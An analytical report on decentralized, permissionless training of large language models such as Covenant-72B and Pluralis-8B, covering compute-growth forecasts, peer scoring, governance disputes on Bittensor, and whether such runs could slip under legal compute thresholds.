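Covenant-72B-Chat scores 19 points below GPT-4 on MMLU. GPT-4 is less than 14 points below the maximum of 100%, so later models can improve on its score by only that much. Epoch AI notes that models of very different ability get nearly the same result when scores approach 0% or 100%. The index rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

Harder tests have the opposite problem, since weak models fail almost everything. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 88% in the hardest tier. Epoch AI's data shows that GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025, solved 7% on an earlier version. GPT-5 nano's index was about 139, more than 20 points above the likely level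 of Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B-Chat solved only 26.3% of the school competition problems in MATH, a much easier test, so it would probably score close to zero on FrontierMath.

Older tests also don't measure the work people now use frontier models for. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index. Covenant-72B-Chat could hardly attempt such work, because Lidin and colleagues trained it on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, which a long document or a modest computer program would fill.

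The index can be translated very roughly into the length of tasks a model can complete, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long the tasks take people. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of task length. If this also held for older models, a gap of 42 to 45 points would mean that the frontier models of March 2026 could handle tasks several hundred times as long. The relation may well fail at the lower end of the index, so the estimate is a better guide to the kind of difference than to its exact size.

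### Testing the forecast

The hope that networks will catch up rests mainly on their growth. Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold. On those trends, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year:

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, or the middle of 2031. That fits a starting gap of about 2,000 better than one of 1,000, perhaps because Epoch AI used the unrounded size of Consilience. The twentyfold rate also depends on the dates used. Epoch AI derives it from 600,000-fold total growth since 2020, which is about 20 times a year over four and a half years but only 14 over five.

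The largest decentralized runs have grown more slowly since INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B came 15 months later and used eight times as much compute, which is growth of about fivefold a year, no faster than the frontier. The rate is even lower when measured from Consilience, whose main checkpoints the Psyche Foundation last updated in August 2025. Covenant-72B came seven months after that update and used 1.65 times as much compute as Consilience. Growth of twentyfold a year would have meant a 5.7-fold increase over those seven months.

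To stay on the same trend, a network would have had to finish a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, 33 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Among later joint runs, those with enough published information to calculate their compute were much smaller. Pluralis-8B took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, and Orion-100B and Pluralis-13B took less. Teutonic-II could set a record for size, but probably not for compute. With 7.3 billion active parameters, it would need about 360 trillion text tokens to reach 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 24 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 8B.

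A few runs are thin evidence for a growth rate, and one very large run could put the networks back on trend. Frontier growth could also slow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. The time needed to close a gap of 1,000 times varies enormously with these assumptions:

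| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5 times | 5 years |
| 14 times | 5 times | 7 years |
| 20 times | 3.3 times | 4 years |
| 5 times | 3.3 times | 17 years |
| 5 times | 5 times | Never |

The last two rows use the growth from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. Growth since 2020 gives some support to Brukhman's statement that decentralized networks are closing the gap "faster than either" the United States or China, but the growth between those two models does not.

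### How much computing a network could gather

Epoch AI looked for limits to these trends in the largest networks built so far. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. That is 40 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, but one twenty-fifth of that used for Grok 4. By contrast, the largest data centre in late 2025 could do more than 20 training runs of GPT-4's size every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*).

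Folding@home is a generous comparison for decentralized training, because its machines, like SETI@home's, could work independently. If Epoch AI's estimated penalty for 10,000 nodes applied, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre.

The limit could be much higher if decentralized training attracted as much hardware investment as Bitcoin. Epoch AI multiplied the Bitcoin network's computing rate by the cost of building mining capacity and valued its equipment at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This comparison by cost is more cautious than Long's comparison by electricity use, because Bitcoin uses 17 gigawatts, about 17 times as much as that site.

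From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks might become 30 to 3,000 times faster, and that longer runs could raise training compute 50 to 5,000 times. It thought this would allow the current growth to continue for three to six years. But at twentyfold a year, training compute would increase that much in 1.3 to 2.8 years. The longer estimate holds only if the limits also rise fivefold a year, or if the calculation uses the fourfold annual rate at which the gap shrinks instead of the twentyfold growth rate.

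Either way, the limits are strong evidence against the forecast. To catch up in five and a half years at twentyfold annual growth, decentralized runs would have to become 14 million times larger. A frontier run would by then use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 1,000 times as much as the Bitcoin-sized run. Epoch AI's conclusion that networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade is therefore stronger than its growth rates alone suggest. Clark took the survey to mean that a decentralized run would probably never rival a frontier one, though it could come much closer than today.

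The builders are right that enough chips exist to train a frontier model. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, of which the largest data centre held less than 2%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of that capacity, also according to Epoch AI. The remaining 4.6 million or so H100-equivalents are still many times what a frontier run needs, but their owners would have to prefer joining a decentralized network to using the chips themselves or renting them to ordinary customers.

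A coin would need to be worth a great deal to pay for training at the scale of frontier models. At the price of late March 2026, the 3,600 TAO that Bittensor creates each day were worth about $1.2 million, or $440 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 alone. If all of Bittensor's new coins went to training, they could pay for about 1,000 peers like those that trained Covenant-72B, at $50 an hour each. In a year, those peers could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Grok 4's total, before any loss of quality from using so many peers. In practice, the coins are shared among more than 100 subnets, most of which do things other than training, and selling so many coins would lower their price.

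### Doing more with less

The builders can reply that they don't need to match the frontier's compute, because better data and methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion text tokens, using roughly 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than twice the compute of Covenant-72B, yet Epoch AI gives Phi-4 an index of 131.0, higher than GPT-4's. A better training recipe also helped Teutonic-I beat the much larger Covenant-72B on most tests.

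Epoch AI partly agrees and expects gains in training and hardware efficiency to keep decentralized models from falling very far behind. On this evidence, a network the size of Templar could plausibly train a model as good as GPT-4. But Phi-4 was trained largely on text generated by other models, so its training efficiency depended on larger existing models.

Frontier companies also benefit from efficiency gains, and they can spend far more on finding them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says companies put much of their compute into experiments to find the best training recipes. It notes that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked some of their improvements in method. So a network that gathered enough chips for a Grok-sized run could still produce a model behind the frontier. Comparisons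 of final training runs also leave out the compute used in the experiments that preceded them.

Starting from an open model shortens the distance much more. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, and Nous Research with Hermes 4.3. A network that improved Kimi K2.5 would begin with an index of 148, a level the frontier had passed with GPT-5 less than six months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap may be larger in practice, since Epoch AI points to some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

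This route could shrink the lag from more than three years to about half a year. However, a company with its own data centres, such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, would do nearly all the pretraining. If such companies stopped giving their models away, as Brukhman warns they might, the networks could keep improving the last open models but would have to do their own pretraining to replace them.

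## Who can join, who is in control and who could stop a run

The builders claim that anyone can join their networks and that nobody can shut the resulting AI down. Bittensor's white paper, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes, calls the network's coin resistant to censorship and stresses that its miners can be anonymous. Even if nobody can freeze the coin, it may still be possible to stop a training run, because a run also needs machines, storage, training text and someone to decide whose work counts.

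### Commodity internet and commodity hardware

New peers could join the Covenant-72B training run without approval, but Templar said participants needed at least eight B200 chips or the equivalent "to be competitive". By a common rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of this size takes about 1.2 terabytes of memory, and eight B200s have roughly 1.5 terabytes.

Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*, a blog post written just after Covenant AI left Bittensor, prices a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000, so one peer's eight chips would cost $240,000 to $320,000. Renting is cheaper, but at Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour, a peer that stayed for all 2,180 hours of the run would still have paid about $109,000.

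Lidin and colleagues claimed only that peers used "commodity internet links", but much of the coverage referred to commodity hardware instead. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* used the phrase "commodity hardware", and Unchained, a crypto news site, wrote of more than 70 independent contributors on such hardware. Readers could easily have pictured gaming PCs. The claim about internet links is also doubtful, because the reported exchange times fit connections of several gigabits per second.

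Skill was another barrier. Learn Bittensor, a guide for newcomers, warns that miners who run only the default code on Subnet 3 will lose their registration. It recommends H100 chips, so it may describe an earlier run, but the competition worked the same way for Covenant-72B. At most 20 peers could contribute to a round. On average 24.4 were active and 16.9 contributed, so about three in ten submissions went unused. The organisers wanted this surplus so that a spare peer could quickly replace one that dropped out. At least 70 identities contributed at some point, but only about 17 servers did at any one time.

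### How Gauntlet scored the peers

Gauntlet, the run's scoring system, chose those contributors. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the original design in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Sam Dare and Jacob Steeves, who fell out a year later, both worked on the design.

In each round, the validator picks a few peers at random and tries out each one's update on the current model:

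LossScore = loss before the update − loss after the update

If an update lowers the loss from 2.500 to 2.497, its score is 0.003. The validator applies the update at reduced strength because one peer's update is noisier than the average of many. The scores still vary widely from round to round, so Gauntlet ranks the tested peers by score and feeds only the ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In simulations, a peer that processed twice as much text as usual earned a clearly higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind quickly dropped in the ratings.

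Peers can read one another's uploads, so a lazy peer could copy a good update and submit it as its own. To discourage this, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of text and checks whether the update helps more on that text than on a random sample. It records +1 if so and −1 if not, and keeps a running average, μ. An honest peer's μ should rise well above zero. A copier's should stay near zero, because the copied update has no special connection to the text assigned to the copier. A peer's final score is:

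score = μ × rating

A copier therefore earns little even when it copies an excellent update. The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of peers to see, for example, whether each upload arrived on time and whether the peer's model still matches the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to about 24% of its former value.

Gauntlet sets pay by subtracting the lowest score from every score and squaring the results. Three peers with scores of 10, 6 and 2 would get 8² = 64, 4² = 16 and 0, which are 80%, 20% and 0% of the pay. The squaring encourages someone with ten chips to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones. That makes the network more efficient but favours large operators, which is awkward for a project that aims to democratize training.

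A hostile peer might try to ruin the model by sending updates with enormous values. In the Covenant-72B run, the system scaled each update relative to the median size so no single peer could dominate the average. In the earlier paper, Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may fail to detect a malicious peer, or may detect it only after one bad update has gone into the model.

### What the organisers decided

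Several validators can score peers on Bittensor, and the network combines their results. In the original design, however, the validator with the largest stake (the most coins committed to the network) supplied both the checkpoints newcomers started from and the list of peers whose updates everyone should use. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggested that later versions could decentralize both tasks. The largest validator still maintained the checkpoints during the Covenant-72B run. According to Templar, it sometimes ran out of memory or failed in other ways, and peers then fell out of sync.

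Peers could ignore the validator's list, but their models would then drift from the validator's and their pay would fall. Lidin and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the system "easily propagate various control mechanisms". For example, the organisers shortened the time allowed for each round when peers found ways to work faster, and they also changed the learning schedule during the run.

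The organisers also chose the training text, and the peers who supplied the computing power had no vote on it. The organisers converted the text into tokens in advance and hosted the files that peers downloaded. Gauntlet checked whether peers had trained on their assigned portions, so a peer that used other text risked losing its reward.

The peers exchanged updates through Cloudflare's online storage. Each peer opened its own storage area and published its read key on the blockchain. This avoided connecting home and office networks directly and gave every upload a reliable time stamp. Lidin and colleagues concede that the system is only as reliable as the storage company. But other companies offer the same standard storage format, so if Cloudflare had refused to host the files, the peers could probably have moved elsewhere after an interruption.

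### The Authorizer

Pluralis-8B had much lower hardware requirements. A contributor needed a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Pluralis also excluded nearly all data-centre chips, including those in the eight-chip servers that trained Covenant-72B, because it wanted to test the system under difficult conditions.

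Admission was more centralized, however. Every machine had to go through the Authorizer, a single program run by Pluralis. It could check the machine's hardware and connection, whether other peers could reach it, and whether its software was an unmodified copy of the company's. It then assigned the machine to a stage of the model and issued a signed credential with an expiry date. Other peers could verify the signature themselves, so the Authorizer didn't have to approve every exchange. Pluralis could remove a peer by not renewing its credential.

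Avraham and colleagues give practical reasons for this arrangement. An unknown machine may be too slow, unreliable or hostile, and rejecting it at the start does less harm than removing it later. They admitted newcomers gradually because each arrival forces the peers' shared directory to reorganize. The company could also change the admission rules during the run without a restart.

Pluralis allowed about 60 outside machines at a time, and the run reached that limit within two days of opening. Over the whole run, 612 clients, counted by internet address, asked to join, and the Authorizer admitted 208 of them (34%) at least once. The clients sent 3.3 million requests, because most kept trying automatically. About 89% of rejections happened because the run was full, and 10.5% because the request was malformed. Other causes, including modified software, accounted for less than 0.5%. Clients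 that eventually got in waited a median of 5.8 hours.

Most of those Pluralis turned away had tried to join when the run was full, so these figures don't suggest favouritism, and the run fits the usual meaning of permissionless reasonably well. But the limit on places matters for the claim that anyone can take part, and Pluralis could bar any person or machine. It also trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps.

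### The stages that only Pluralis ran

Outsiders could work only on the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, with about 30% of the network's rated computing power. It also ran machines in the middle stages, which probably brought its share above half.

Avraham and colleagues explain that the first and last stages ran on stable cloud machines with fast connections. The slowest stage limits the speed of the whole system, so the team kept control of these two in order to adjust their capacity as needed. The first stage may be easier to open in future, because the restriction on the model's weights reduced the load on its machines to about that of the middle stages.

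Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They describe a network without central coordination as a goal for later.

The claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" was not true of Pluralis itself. The company had machines in all seven stages and saved checkpoints from them to cloud storage, so it had every part of the model. The contributors' five stages contained only 20 of the 32 layers, so even if all 330 contributor machines had pooled their weights, 12 layers would have been missing. Galaxy had argued that nobody could alter or revoke a finished model under Pluralis's design, but the company could do both with Pluralis-8B.

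### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, about a month after presenting Covenant-72B, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the statement by the company's founder, Sam Dare. Three people, known as the triumvirate, approve network upgrades through a multisig, an account that requires several signatures. Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, effectively controlled it and deployed changes whenever he liked.

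Dare also accused Steeves of four specific actions against Covenant AI:

- suspending emissions, the newly created coins that the network pays out, to its three subnets
- removing its power to moderate its own community channels
- retiring its subnet infrastructure without agreement
- selling large amounts of its coins at moments of conflict, to put pressure on the team

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he could not suspend emissions and had no more privileges than any other TAO holder. He had sold some of his coins in the three subnets because, he said, they weren't running and were "burning" nearly all their rewards, which means withholding them from miners. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He denied removing Dare as a moderator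 but admitted temporarily stopping him from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

The dispute over payments may be partly about wording. Emissions then depended on investors' net deposits, so a large investor could reduce a team's income by selling. Steeves acknowledged that his sales affected emissions in this way. Dare could therefore be right that Steeves's actions cost the team money, even if Steeves is right that he had no power to suspend its payments.

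A TAO Daily article published before the quarrel became public supports Steeves on the burning. It reported that Subnet 3's leadership had chosen to withhold 50% of miners' rewards during the Covenant-72B run and 95% to 100% afterwards. But it also reported that Subnet 3 was holding a contest for the most efficient training code, with the leading miner earning roughly $5,000 a day, which casts doubt on his statement that the subnets weren't running. Withholding miners' rewards also doesn't explain a loss of income for the subnet's owner, who receives a separate share.

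Some evidence supports Dare on the broader question of control. According to index.vn, which cites the network's own documents, the three members of the triumvirate work for the Opentensor Foundation. Under an arrangement meant to be temporary, they have root permissions, the highest level of access to the network, and govern alongside a senate. Steeves listed the foundation as his affiliation in the 2025 paper on Gauntlet. This shows that a few people connected to one organisation held unusual power, but not that Steeves could direct the other signatories.

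On the evening of the announcement, Steeves posted that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership", meaning that control of a subnet would depend on how long its team committed its coins. An ordinary investor could propose such a rule, but Steeves wrote as though it was already settled. In June the network changed how it divides emissions among subnets. Whoever can approve such changes can affect every team's income, even if they can't single one out.

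Covenant AI's own conduct also drew criticism. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* cites blockchain records showing that Dare sold subnet coins worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. TAO Daily places the sale after the announcement, but CryptoSlate places it before, when the buyers could not have known that the team was leaving. The reported value gives a clue:

$10 million ÷ 37,000 ≈ $270 per TAO

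TAO traded at about $337 just before the announcement and fell as low as $262 afterwards. The figures are rounded, but they fit a sale after the announcement better than one before it. Blockchain timestamps could show which came first.

Bittensor kept working after the team left. Astrid Intelligence, a company with a financial interest in the network, took this as proof that no single participant could disrupt its core functions, according to Morningstar's *IN BRIEF*. That is a fair description of the blockchain, but Steeves replaced joint training on Subnet 3 with Teutonic, a contest between complete models. No later joint run on Bittensor has come close to Covenant-72B's training compute.

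### Who could have stopped the runs

The table lists the parties that could have interrupted each run and what each could have done. It is based on how the systems worked, because nobody outside the projects appears to have tried to interrupt a run.

| Party | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Covenant AI could withdraw the training text and stop maintaining the software | Pluralis could end the run at once by switching off the first or last stage |
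| Validator or gatekeeper | The largest validator could stop supplying checkpoints | The Authorizer could stop admitting peers and renewing credentials |
| Storage host | Cloudflare could block the exchange of updates | The checkpoint host could keep new contributors from joining |
| Cloud landlord | Landlords could remove rented peers, but would have to remove many | Pluralis's landlord could halt the run by closing the first or last stage |
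| Coin issuer | Those who set Bittensor's rules could cut the peers' pay | None, because no coin paid the contributors |

Covenant-72B depended on more parties, but most were easier to replace. Another validator could have taken over, and peers could have found new storage. Losing the coin payments would have been harder to overcome, since a peer renting eight B200s spent about $1,200 a day. Covenant AI would also have been hard to replace in practice, because its staff noticed when the loss stopped falling and decided what to change.

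Pluralis-8B depended far more on one company, Pluralis, and would have stopped without it, however many volunteers wanted to continue. But the project attracted contributors without paying them in coins, although some may have hoped for a reward later.

A run can also end for financial reasons, without anyone intending to censor it. Macrocosmos, for example, stopped Orion-100B early to save money. A network that pays for its own computing can run out of funds, as a conventional laboratory can.

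### Stopping a run and recalling a model

Stopping a run prevents a model from improving but does not take it away from people who already have it. Recalling a model is much harder if its developers have published the weights.

Covenant AI released Covenant-72B's checkpoints on Hugging Face under an open licence. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and cloud companies could refuse to run the model, but neither could erase copies other people had downloaded. The April dispute was a modest test of whether the model would stay available. The team left the network and its subnet changed purpose, but Dendrite Holdings still published new test scores for the model in August, apparently from its own testing.

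The published checkpoints also make it harder to stop a run for good. If someone had shut down Covenant-72B halfway through, another group could have continued training from the latest checkpoint on largely the same public text. Renting 17 servers of the same kind would have cost about $20,000 a day, and the group would still have needed people who understood the system.

The claim of censorship resistance is strongest for models whose weights have been published, because downloaded copies can't be recalled. This protection comes from publishing the weights, regardless of how the model was trained. Meta trained Llama 2 70B in its own data centres, and downloaded copies of it are equally safe from a recall. Decentralized training could add protection only for future models.

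Pluralis's plan to keep the weights within the network gives up this protection. If users can reach a model only through machines that hold separate parts of it, shutting down one stage makes the model unavailable to everyone. Many copies of each stage under different owners would reduce that risk. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis owned every copy of the first and last stages.

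## Whether permissionless training could escape compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking or limiting the chips and the computation used to train it. It works only if regulators can find the computing power. At present, a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, frontier training fills data centres too large to hide, and the developers are well-known companies. Lawmakers also use training compute as a rough measure of a model's capability, so a law can set a compute threshold and apply the strictest duties only to models above it.

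Permissionless training could weaken this system in two ways. A network might train a dangerous model with less compute than any legal threshold. Or it might exceed a threshold on machines so scattered, and with owners so hard to identify, that no authority could find or stop the run. Epoch AI warned in its survey that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier.

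### The thresholds in law

The European Union has the lowest threshold now in use. Under guidelines the European Commission released in July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The Commission's earlier working paper had proposed 10²² (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The 10²³ figure is only an indicator. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model above it is exempt if the model can't perform a wide range of tasks competently, and a model below it may be covered if it can.

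Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is well over this threshold. Consilience, at 2.9 × 10²³, is also over it, but it scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so its makers could argue that it isn't competent enough to count. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B exceed the threshold in the working paper but not the final one.

The consequences for an open model are mild. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* exempt providers of open-source models from some obligations. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they show how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Covenant AI has a good claim to the exemption because it published its model's weights under an open licence. Pluralis would have a weaker claim because it doesn't intend to release complete weights.

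The stricter European rules begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that threshold, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as consolidated in July 2026). The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact. It must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

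California's threshold is ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

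Several federal proposals set the threshold at 10²⁶. The July 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, uses this number, though Trahan has since revised the bill. A federal draft known as the Great American AI Act also uses it, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill with the same threshold, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to congressional approval.

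| Threshold (FLOP) | Rule | Status | Covenant-72B's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU indicator of a general-purpose model | In use, not binding | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | Law | About a twentieth |
| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier model | Law | About a two-hundredth |
| 10²⁶ | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Proposed | About a two-hundredth |

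Some proposals do not depend on such a number. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Such a ban would apply to networks as well as companies, but officials would still have to find out what a network was training.

### Who counts as the developer

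A threshold is useful only if someone has to obey the rules that apply above it. California's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The word "initiated" fits the organiser of a permissionless run quite well. Covenant AI, for example, chose the model's design and training text and decided when the run would end, though other people supplied the machines. The company could still dispute whether it "used" computing power that belonged to strangers. Individual peers would be hard to cover, since each does only a small part of the work.

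The organiser of a permissionless run also can't know its total compute in advance, because nobody knows how many peers will join. The figure can be uncertain even afterwards. The two estimates for Covenant-72B differ by about 12%, which doesn't matter at that size but would matter for a run that ended just below a threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

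The laws also set revenue or spending thresholds, which a network could fall below however much compute it used. In California, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. Bittensor as a whole earns far less, even by Wu's high estimate of $43 million a quarter. A smaller developer that trained a frontier model would have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious safety incidents within 15 days.

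The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Its "large" tier covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would create a public register of frontier developers and their owners, but *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the register starts at the large tier. A network could pass 10²⁶ FLOP for well under $1 billion and so stay below that tier.

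These gaps exist because lawmakers wanted to spare small companies, so a start-up training in one rented building would benefit from them as much as a decentralized network would. According to the California law's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

### How long a network would need

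Covenant-72B's 20 peers worked at about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The paper on their training method, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, supports this figure. It reports batches of about 8 million text tokens per step, and at 30 steps every 20 minutes that comes to 8.7 × 10¹⁶. At the slightly lower speed, the network would reach the two higher thresholds in:

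10²⁵ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.7 years

10²⁶ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 37 years

These times assume 20 peers computing without a pause. At the run's average speed, with fewer peers and regular stops to communicate, they rise to 4.6 years for 10²⁵ and 46 years for 10²⁶. Epoch AI's published speed for the same network, which is probably about ten times too high, would give four months and three and a half years.

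An organiser would probably recruit more peers rather than wait decades. Each Covenant-72B peer averaged about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, including pauses. The last column of the table shows how many peers would be needed to finish in 100 days at that rate. No law described here uses a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a future law or treaty might set a lower limit than today's.

| Training compute | Covenant-72B's network | Pluralis-8B's network | Covenant-type peers needed for 100 days |
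|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 13 days | 130 days | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.5 months | 3.6 years | 28 |
| 10²⁵ | 3.7 years | 36 years | 280 |
| 10²⁶ | 37 years | 360 years | 2,800 |

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 280 servers, or 2,300 B200 chips. Renting them for 100 days at $50 per server per hour would cost about $34 million. At the late March 2026 price, Bittensor creates about $120 million worth of new coins in that time. The network could in principle pay for the run with a little over a quarter of those coins, if it could sell them without lowering the price. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $340 million, nearly three times the value of all the new coins.

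Bigger runs would also need changes to the method. With 280 contributors, downloading everyone's updates would take about 16 minutes per round at the speed Covenant-72B's peers seem to have had, on top of 20 minutes of computing. If Epoch AI's estimate of how much efficiency is lost by adding peers holds, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with 280 peers would produce a model about as good as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre. The legal thresholds are set in operations, so a network that reached one would have a weaker model than a conventional developer that used the same amount of compute.

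### Why escape might become possible

The technical part of the argument is the strongest. Strangers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, and Epoch AI expects that slow connections won't limit the size of such runs soon. If the largest runs keep growing as fast as they did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, about fivefold a year, one would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in mid-2029. At the twentyfold annual rate Epoch AI found for the years since 2020, the dates would be spring 2027 and the end of 2027.

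A network could reach these thresholds without catching up with the frontier. Frontier developers passed 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, and their largest training runs may now use around 50 times that. So even if Epoch AI is right that networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, a network could still cross every threshold in the table before 2030.

The compute needed for a given level of ability is also falling. Phi-4 outscored GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index less than two years after GPT-4's release, with about a twenty-fourth of the compute. If developers could repeat that, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2028, only nine times as much as Covenant-72B used. Phi-4 depended on text from bigger models, so this may exaggerate the trend. But a slower decline would eventually have the same effect, and an unchanged legal threshold would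 offer less protection each year.

Starting from an existing open model is easier than training one from scratch. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out that post-training suits scattered machines particularly well because it needs less communication. They expect powerful models to become easier for many people to obtain and own.

The European rules would rarely cover a network that did this. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, as indicated by using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the network would have to add more than 10²⁴, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. If the network can't estimate the original's compute and the model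 poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about seven times Covenant-72B's compute. The rule is sensible for the thousands of people who make small changes to open models, but compute is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning can add.

But the evidence that networks can make such improvements is mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that this may have been caused by flaws common to this kind of training rather than by decentralization.

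The larger worry for Kryś and colleagues is control over a network in which peers coordinate directly, replace failed machines automatically and verify each other's work. No organiser or server would be essential, so officials would have no obvious person to hold responsible and nothing to switch off. Kryś and colleagues note that people in the field, including Long, recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. No project had built a fully decentralized training network when the paper was written, and none of the large runs since then has been fully decentralized.

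### Why escape is unlikely soon

The record since March 2026 is the simplest reason to doubt that permissionless training could escape compute governance. The later joint runs with published figures used much less compute than Covenant-72B, and the company behind that model has left the network that paid its peers. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that the decentralized start-ups had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by the end of that year. None of the decentralized pretraining runs came close. Forecasts based on growth rates warrant the same caution as the start-ups' targets.

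The main obstacle is getting enough chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 2,300 B200s, a tiny part of the world's supply, but these are data-centre chips that other customers will pay for, and most of their owners have no reason to join. Home graphics cards are far more common and harder to track. However, the Pluralis-8B network, where most contributors used such cards, ran at only about a tenth of the speed of Covenant-72B's network and would have to become 130 times faster to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

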